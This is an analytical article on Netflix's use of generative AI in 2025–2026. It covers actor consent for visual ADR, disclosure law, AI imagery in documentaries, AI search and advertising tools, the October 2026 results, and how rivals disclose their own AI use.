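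Suppose the director decides after filming that an actor should say "I forgive you" instead of "I can't forgive you". The actor records the new line, and an effects company uses generative AI to change his mouth movements to match. This is visual ADR, which Netflix lists as a use requiring caution. The plan fails the fourth principle because the material is final, and it raises a question under the fifth because it alters a performance. The partner has to get Netflix's written approval before the work starts, and it is safest to get the actor's documented consent too.

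The actor's consent to the new recording may not cover changes to his face. Netflix warns against changing a performance's emotional tone or intent and, according to Cineuropa, considers even subtle changes a possible legal and reputational problem. Here the change reverses the meaning of the scene. The actor should see the altered shot, or at least know exactly what it will show, before he agrees. His face is also personal data, so the effects company can't simply upload the footage to a public tool.

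On an American production, the SAG-AFTRA contract also applies. Its 2023 rules generally require consent for digital alterations unless the performance stays substantially as scripted and recorded. That exception would cover removing a microphone from the actor's collar but not reversing his line. Netflix's phrase "where applicable" means the union requirements don't apply to a production with no union agreement, so the actor there has to rely on Netflix's rules and his own contract.

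### What viewers are told

Netflix doesn't appear to label titles made with generative AI, either on the page where members choose what to watch or at the start of playback. It has mostly disclosed its use of the technology in letters to shareholders, in interviews and at industry events. At Busan, Sung Q Lee, a senior production director for the Asia-Pacific region, repeated the figure of about 300 but didn't list the titles. The A.V. Club complained that AI was entering programmes without viewers' knowledge. It took the figure to cover "the past few years", although Netflix's letter gives it for 2026 alone.

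Individual productions have sometimes disclosed more. The credits of *Dog and Boy* listed the background designer as "AI (+Human)" without naming the person. *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, a 2022 Netflix documentary series, used an AI version of Warhol's voice with his estate's permission and disclosed this on screen in the first episode.

The law requires little more. The most relevant rule is in the European Union's AI Act and, under the Act's timetable, has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as generated or altered material that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Evidently artistic or fictional works need only disclose that they contain such material, and can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing.

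*Brasil 70* is plainly fiction, so a line in the credits might satisfy the rule even if its generated crowds count as deep fakes. A documentary is a harder case because viewers expect it to be true. An invented city that resembles no real place would probably need no disclosure. The Act puts the duty to disclose on whoever uses the AI system, which could be the effects company, the producer or Netflix.

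American disclosure rules mostly do not cover finished films, and no federal law requires Netflix to label an AI-generated crowd. California's AI Transparency Act, in effect since August 2026, is aimed at companies that offer large generative AI systems to the public, and it exempts services that provide only television, streaming or films not made by their users. A New York law in effect since June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in advertisements, but it does not apply to programmes.

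Viewers would learn very little from a single "made with AI" label, because on the broadest reading of Netflix's count it would appear on a series whose designer once generated a mood board as well as on *The American Experiment*. A more useful credit would distinguish AI used in planning from AI used in finished images, and would list the sequences. Netflix should have the records to write one.

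### AI images in *The American Experiment*

The case for disclosure is stronger in documentaries because viewers may treat the pictures as evidence. In April 2024, before Netflix published its rules, viewers noticed misshapen hands and other oddities in photographs in *What Jennifer Did*, a Netflix true-crime documentary about a Canadian woman convicted of arranging an attack on her parents. An executive producer of the documentary said the photographs of her were real and that film-makers had altered the backgrounds to protect the source. Even by that account, the documentary showed viewers altered photographs of a real person without warning them.

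In its guidance, Netflix now tells partners to avoid footage that people could mistake for real events. *The American Experiment* is a milder case because few viewers will think the American Revolution was filmed. Documentaries have long used re-enactments, paintings and maps to show events that nobody filmed. These can mislead too. Emanuel Leutze's *Washington Crossing the Delaware*, painted in 1851, shows a flag that Congress adopted only in the year after the crossing.

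A painting has a known artist and date, and historians have had more than 170 years to point out the flag, but a generated shot that is on screen for four seconds has no known artist or date unless the production supplies them. If the buttons on a uniform are wrong, a viewer can't tell whether a historical adviser chose them, the costume department made a mistake, or a model generated them and nobody checked. Realistic pictures make this worse because people readily accept a photographic image as a record of how things looked.

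There is little published reaction to the series's AI images apart from POV Magazine's article on the place of AI in documentaries. Historians do not appear to have published a detailed assessment of the battles or crowds, and without a list of the generated shots, they would have to guess which ones to assess.

In its 2024 guidelines on generative AI, the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of researchers who find and license historical material for documentaries, asks film-makers to prefer original sources where these exist, keep a record of generated material during production, and tell the audience about it, for example with an on-screen label or a credit. Keeping the record would be easy for a series with 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, since Netflix must have already tracked the footage to calculate that total.

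## Where the disclosure fits in Netflix's AI strategy

In its July 2026 letter, Netflix described uses of AI for viewers, production and advertisers, each meant to earn money in a different way. Members who quickly find something to watch are less likely to cancel, cheaper effects shots let a production put more on screen for the same budget, and better advertising tools should attract more advertisers. Netflix gave a revenue target only for advertising, about $3 billion for 2026, so investors could check only that area against a number.

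### Finding something to watch

Besides the voice and everyday-language search in the July letter, Netflix was using language models to understand what members like. The company was already testing a "conversational search experience" in October 2025, according to ETCentric's *Netflix Highlights Tech and Innovation in Q3 Earnings Report*.

Older search engines mostly match words. Someone who types "funny heist film, not too violent" may get poor results, because few titles or descriptions contain those words. A language model can turn the request into a list of numbers, called a vector, and do the same for a description of each title. The software then ranks titles by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, often with this formula:

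similarity = (*q* · *t*) / (|*q*| × |*t*|),

where *q* is the request and *t* is the title. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for humour and one for violence. A request at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.99 against a comic caper at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.42 against a grim thriller at (0.3, 0.9). Real systems use hundreds of numbers without such tidy meanings, and usually take the member's viewing history into account as well. Netflix did not describe its own method in the July letter.

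The same technique can help with new releases. A system that learns only from what people watch has no data on a series the day it arrives, but a language model can compare the series' description with those of older titles. Voice search adds a speech-to-text step, which is useful on a television because typing with a remote is slow.

Netflix has long argued that its recommendations save more money than they cost. In 2015, Netflix executives Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt wrote that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing. They estimated that personalization and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations. The estimate covered the whole system and was made years before Netflix added language models. The gain from improving a system that already works well is likely to be much smaller.

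Even a small gain could be valuable, though. If 2 per cent of Netflix's approximately 330 million households cancelled each month, and better search cut that to 1.9 per cent, the company would lose 330,000 fewer households a month, each bringing in about $13 a month at its forecast revenue for 2026. The cancellation rates are hypothetical, but they show why Netflix would invest in a feature that most members barely notice.

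Netflix gave no results for any of these features in July. It did not report how many members use the new search, how often a search leads a member to play something, or whether members who have it cancel less. The company routinely tests changes by giving them to only some members, so it probably has at least some of these figures.

The public viewing data can't fill the gap. Stout cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that average monthly viewing per member fell from 66 hours in the first half of 2023 to about 49 in 2026. This drop doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the recommendations Netflix spent those years improving. Total viewing rose slightly over the period, from about 93 billion hours to 97 billion, while the number of paying households grew from about 235 million to 330 million. Much of that growth followed Netflix's decision in 2023 to charge people who had been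 sharing someone else's account. Two households that shared an account used to appear in the data as one heavy user and now appear as two lighter ones, so the average would have fallen even if nobody had changed their habits.

### More programme for each dollar

For production, Netflix offered as evidence the count of roughly 300 titles, three named productions and the cost claim about *The American Experiment*. None of it measures whether a dollar spent on programmes now brings in or keeps more members than it used to, which is the result that matters most to shareholders.

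Dividing content amortization by hours watched gives a rough measure of what Netflix gets for its money. By that measure, an hour of viewing cost Netflix about 8.0 cents in the first half of 2025 and 8.8 cents in the first half of 2026, because amortization rose 11 per cent and viewing rose only 2 per cent. If AI was giving Netflix more for its money, other factors outweighed the gain.

This isn't a fair test. Viewing hours are a poor measure of value, as Peters argued in July, and much of the amortization is for titles that predate the tools. The same calculation will be more informative in 2028, if Netflix still publishes total hours then.

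### Selling and making advertisements

Netflix said that in the second quarter it had extended its AI tools to cover advertising campaigns from planning to reporting. In planning, software can forecast how many people in a target audience a campaign will reach. Generative AI can then help make the advertisement. In May 2025, for example, Netflix announced formats that combine an advertiser's product with the look of a Netflix programme. Once the campaign is running, software can move spending towards the placements that work best, and later report the results.

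Revenue from a set of advertising slots depends on how many Netflix sells and at what price:

revenue = slots available × share sold × price per thousand ÷ 1,000.

To use invented numbers, a service that had a billion advertising slots a month and sold half of them at $25 per thousand would bring in $12.5 million. It would bring in $15 million if it sold 60 per cent at the same price, or half at $30. AI could help sell more slots by making it easier for small companies to buy them, or raise the price by matching advertisements to viewers more closely. But selling more slots can also lower the average price. If the extra buyers are small businesses that pull it down to $22, selling 60 per cent of the slots would bring in only $13.2 million.

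Netflix's plan explicitly includes small advertisers. In July it wrote that it was opening live programmes and "Pause Ads", which appear when a viewer pauses, to programmatic buying, in which software buys the slots automatically. It said the manual work of buying these slots had kept smaller buyers out. PPC Land's *Netflix Q1 2026 revenue hits $12.25B as ads business chases $3B target* reports that Netflix had more than 4,000 advertisers by the spring, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. Ansari and Savla put second-quarter advertising revenue growth at 79.8 per cent. The periods don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that most of the growth came from having more advertisers, and relatively little from higher spending per advertiser.

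Netflix credited the growth in advertisers to its programmes, its AI tools, its own advertising platform and programmatic buying. It did not separate their effects, so the growth doesn't show that AI attracted advertisers. Netflix also did not say how many campaigns used the AI tools or whether those campaigns performed better. An advertiser might have joined because Netflix had acquired the rights to more American football.

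### From single examples to a count

Netflix's public account of AI in production changed a lot between July 2025 and July 2026, mainly in the kind of evidence it offered.

| When | What was new in Netflix's account | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Generated footage on screen "for the very first time" | One scene in *The Eternaut* |
| October 2025 | A "significant opportunity" for members, creators and the business | *Happy Gilmore 2* and *Billionaires' Bunker* |
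| April 2026 | AI could make content "even more impactful" | The purchase of InterPositive |
| July 2026 | "Roughly 300 of our titles" | A count, three productions and figures for 17 minutes of footage |

The July 2025 announcement raised some eyebrows, according to Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings*, and Netflix published its rules for production partners soon afterwards. In October it gave shareholders two more examples. The makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* had used generative AI to make characters look younger in a flashback, and the producers of the Spanish series *Billionaires' Bunker* had used it before filming to picture costumes and sets. The second example shows that Netflix already regarded planning work as a use of generative AI worth reporting, which matters for interpreting the later count.

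In the same letter, Netflix presented AI as an opportunity for the whole company. ETCentric noted that Netflix was also using AI to test advertising formats and adapt promotional material for different languages. By April Netflix had bought an AI company, but it was still describing particular projects and plans. Lang's remark that Netflix had previously discussed only a handful of examples also applies to its January and April statements. Netflix therefore moved to a company-wide count in July 2026.

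Netflix's reporting rules may have made the count possible. Before August 2025, Netflix had no published requirement for partners to report their use of generative AI, and 2026 was the first calendar year to begin with one in place. That could explain why Netflix gave a figure for 2026 and none for 2025. Sarandos had already made his argument about artists to analysts in October 2025, in nearly the same words, but the evidence had changed much more since then.

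Netflix does not seem to have updated the count in its October 2026 results. Neither Stout, who wrote about the results for a site for people who work in production, nor ABC News' *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (2026) mentions generative AI. A jump to 400 or 500 titles would have interested Stout's readers. The omission is only indirect evidence, and it doesn't show whether Netflix repeated the old count or dropped it. Netflix was still using the old number that month, when Sung Q Lee cited about 300 titles at Busan.

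One quarter without an update would mean little. But if Netflix never updates the number, investors will be unable to track the spread of the tools, and the July figure will be useful mainly as publicity.

### Owning tools as well as hiring them

Netflix owns InterPositive and Eyeline, but it also relies on outside effects companies that choose many of their own tools. In October 2025 it told investors that it had no interest in owning "legacy media networks", according to Forrester. About six weeks later it agreed to buy the studio and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery. Sarandos acknowledged to investors that Netflix was known for being "builders, not buyers". Netflix walked away from that deal in February 2026 and announced the InterPositive purchase in March.

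The slogan was never literally true of production technology, since Netflix had agreed to buy Eyeline's parent business in 2021. It makes more sense as a description of the scale and purpose of Netflix's acquisitions. Warner Bros. would have brought Netflix a century of films and a rival streaming service, whereas InterPositive brought a small team and software for Netflix to develop further. Buying a young company to build on its work is compatible with being a builder, but investors can't predict much about Netflix's next move from a slogan that covers both building and buying.

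Owning its AI tools reduces the risk that a supplier will keep a production's unreleased footage, and lets Netflix's engineers change a tool to suit a particular director. It also means Netflix won't lose access to the tools if a supplier raises its prices, shuts down or is bought by a competitor.

The case against buying InterPositive is mostly about cost and speed. Spread over five years, its reported top price comes to $120 million a year, or $400,000 for each of 300 titles. That would fall to $200,000 if Netflix used generative AI in 600 titles over a full year. A designer who needs only a mood board could use a commercial image generator for a tiny fraction of that. Owning InterPositive makes financial sense only if crews use it for demanding work that they can't do as well with tools anyone can buy. General video models are also improving quickly, so a specialized tool may lose its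 advantage before Netflix has recovered what it paid.

Netflix can reduce that risk by adapting outside models and replacing them when better ones appear. Effects companies can keep using whatever suits each job. Given its size, Netflix will probably own some parts of the process and rent others.

Netflix spent $1.03 billion on technology and development in the third quarter of 2026, about 21 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Netflix ad revenue forecast drops to $2.7B as partner integrations slip* (Rijo, 2026). Content amortization rose only about 6 per cent, to $4.24 billion, but the dollar increases were fairly close, at about $180 million for technology and $230 million for content. Only part of the technology spending is on AI, and the amount is unknown.

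### The October 2026 results, layoffs and change of content chief

On 20 October 2026, Netflix cut its forecast for 2026 advertising revenue from about $3 billion to about $2.7 billion. Three months earlier, it had told shareholders that it was on track for the higher figure. It had also implied that figure in its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter*, which projected that advertising revenue would roughly double. The target had always depended on a strong second half, because four quarters at the second quarter's $618 million would have brought in only about $2.5 billion.

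Netflix blamed the shortfall on a "slightly slower than expected rollout of some ad product capabilities", as quoted in MediaPost's *Netflix Cuts 2026 Ad Projection 10% To $2.7B* (2026). Rijo adds that integrations with partners had also run late. In the earnings interview, Greg Peters said the business was "a bit behind our aggressive target" and called the shortfall a modest short-term hit in exchange for a better long-term position (Patton, *Greg Peters Says Netflix Ad Business Is 'A Bit Behind'*, 2026). Patton also reports that advertisers' advance commitments for the coming season had nearly doubled. This supports Netflix's explanation because it suggests that the company had more trouble delivering products than finding buyers.

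In its published explanation, Netflix did not specify whether AI tools were among the "ad product capabilities" that arrived late. The phrase could include those tools, which Netflix had listed in July among the causes of its advertising growth, but it could equally mean connections to other companies' buying systems or ways of measuring an audience. The cut does show that extending AI tools across the whole advertising business was not enough to reach the target.

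The $300 million shortfall was small for a company of this size. Advertising revenue was still on course to grow by more than 80 per cent, and Netflix cut its total revenue forecast to $51.1 billion, only about $100 million below the middle of its earlier range, because higher subscription revenue covered the other $200 million. Even so, the shortfall is more than Netflix would save in a year if AI halved the cost of 2 per cent of its content budget, so a delay in advertising software can easily matter more to investors than a success in visual effects.

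In *$300 Million Short* (Manfredi, 2026), outside experts recommend better advertising technology and more small and medium-sized advertisers, but they also say Netflix needs to make its programming a "stronger daily habit". Larger battle scenes are unlikely to do that, because people form daily habits around programmes that come out often. Generative AI would help mainly if it let Netflix make more episodes for the same money.

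A week before the results, Netflix announced plans to cut nearly 1,000 jobs, about 6 per cent of its staff, as part of what it called "organizational changes". ABC News described this as its biggest round of cuts in years. Neither ABC News nor Stout links the cuts to AI. Faster effects work would be an odd reason for them, since Netflix hires outside companies for much of that work. The cuts could have had some connection with AI that Netflix didn't mention, but there is no evidence of one so far.

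In the same week, Netflix replaced its chief content officer, Bela Bajaria, with Peter Rice, a former head of television at Disney. The film chief, Dan Lin, also left. Stout reports that the October letter addressed the layoffs but didn't explain the leadership change. In the interview, Sarandos and Peters linked the change to weak viewing in the United States. Sarandos said he wanted to take the company's programmes "to the next level, especially in the U.S.", and called Rice a "quality and volume operator".

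Generative AI could serve both of those aims, and Rice, who took over on 26 October, will have a large say in how far productions use it. But his appointment also shows the limits of AI in Netflix's plans, because the company responded to slowing viewing in its largest market by changing who chooses its programmes. *Netflix Explains How It Will Fix Its Growth Problem* (Cheng and Manfredi, 2026) summarizes the company's answer to investors as better programmes, possible add-on services and the long-term potential of advertising. That list does not include cheaper production. Rice is also responsible for keeping Bajaria's promise that InterPositive's tools would not replace people.

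Netflix said its third-quarter profit margin beat its forecast mainly because of the timing of expenses and slightly higher revenue, according to Rijo. It didn't mention AI here either, though this would have been an obvious place to do so if savings from generative AI had contributed much.

### What rivals disclose

A company-wide count of titles appears to be unusual. Amazon, Disney and Lionsgate have all made or confirmed public statements about AI in production, but none seems to have published a comparable figure.

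Amazon's most detailed example is *House of David*, a biblical drama on its Prime Video service. Wired reported in November 2025 that the second season contained more than 350 shots made with AI, up from about 70 in the first, and that the show's creator, Jon Erwin, defended their use. Unlike Netflix's figure, these numbers measure how much AI work went into a series and how quickly it grew, but they cover only one of Amazon's programmes. Reuters reported in February 2026 that Amazon's film and television studio had also set up a unit to build its own AI production tools, with a limited test for outside partners planned for March. Like Netflix, Amazon therefore seems to have concluded that owning some of the technology is valuable.

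Disney's best-known case is the opening credits of the Marvel series *Secret Invasion*. In 2023, the series' director confirmed that an effects company had used AI to make the credits, and artists criticized the decision. The company said AI had not replaced any artists' jobs. The director confirmed a single use after the fact and under pressure, whereas Netflix volunteered a total to its shareholders.

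In September 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, announced that it would let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its film and television library. It had no results to report yet, but one of its executives predicted savings of millions of dollars. A year later TheWrap reported that the project had run into difficulties, partly because the library was too small to train a capable model. Netflix's catalogue of originals is larger, but its size would still limit any attempt to build a video generator from Netflix's own programmes alone.

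Netflix has more reason than these companies to prefer a count. It makes so many programmes that even light use of AI across them produces an impressive total, while a studio that releases 15 films a year would gain little from announcing that it had used AI in 12 of them. Netflix also presents itself to investors as both a technology company and an entertainment company. A rival could be using generative AI just as widely but expect publishing the number to bring only trouble with unions and audiences, so Netflix's greater openness is not evidence that it uses the tools more.
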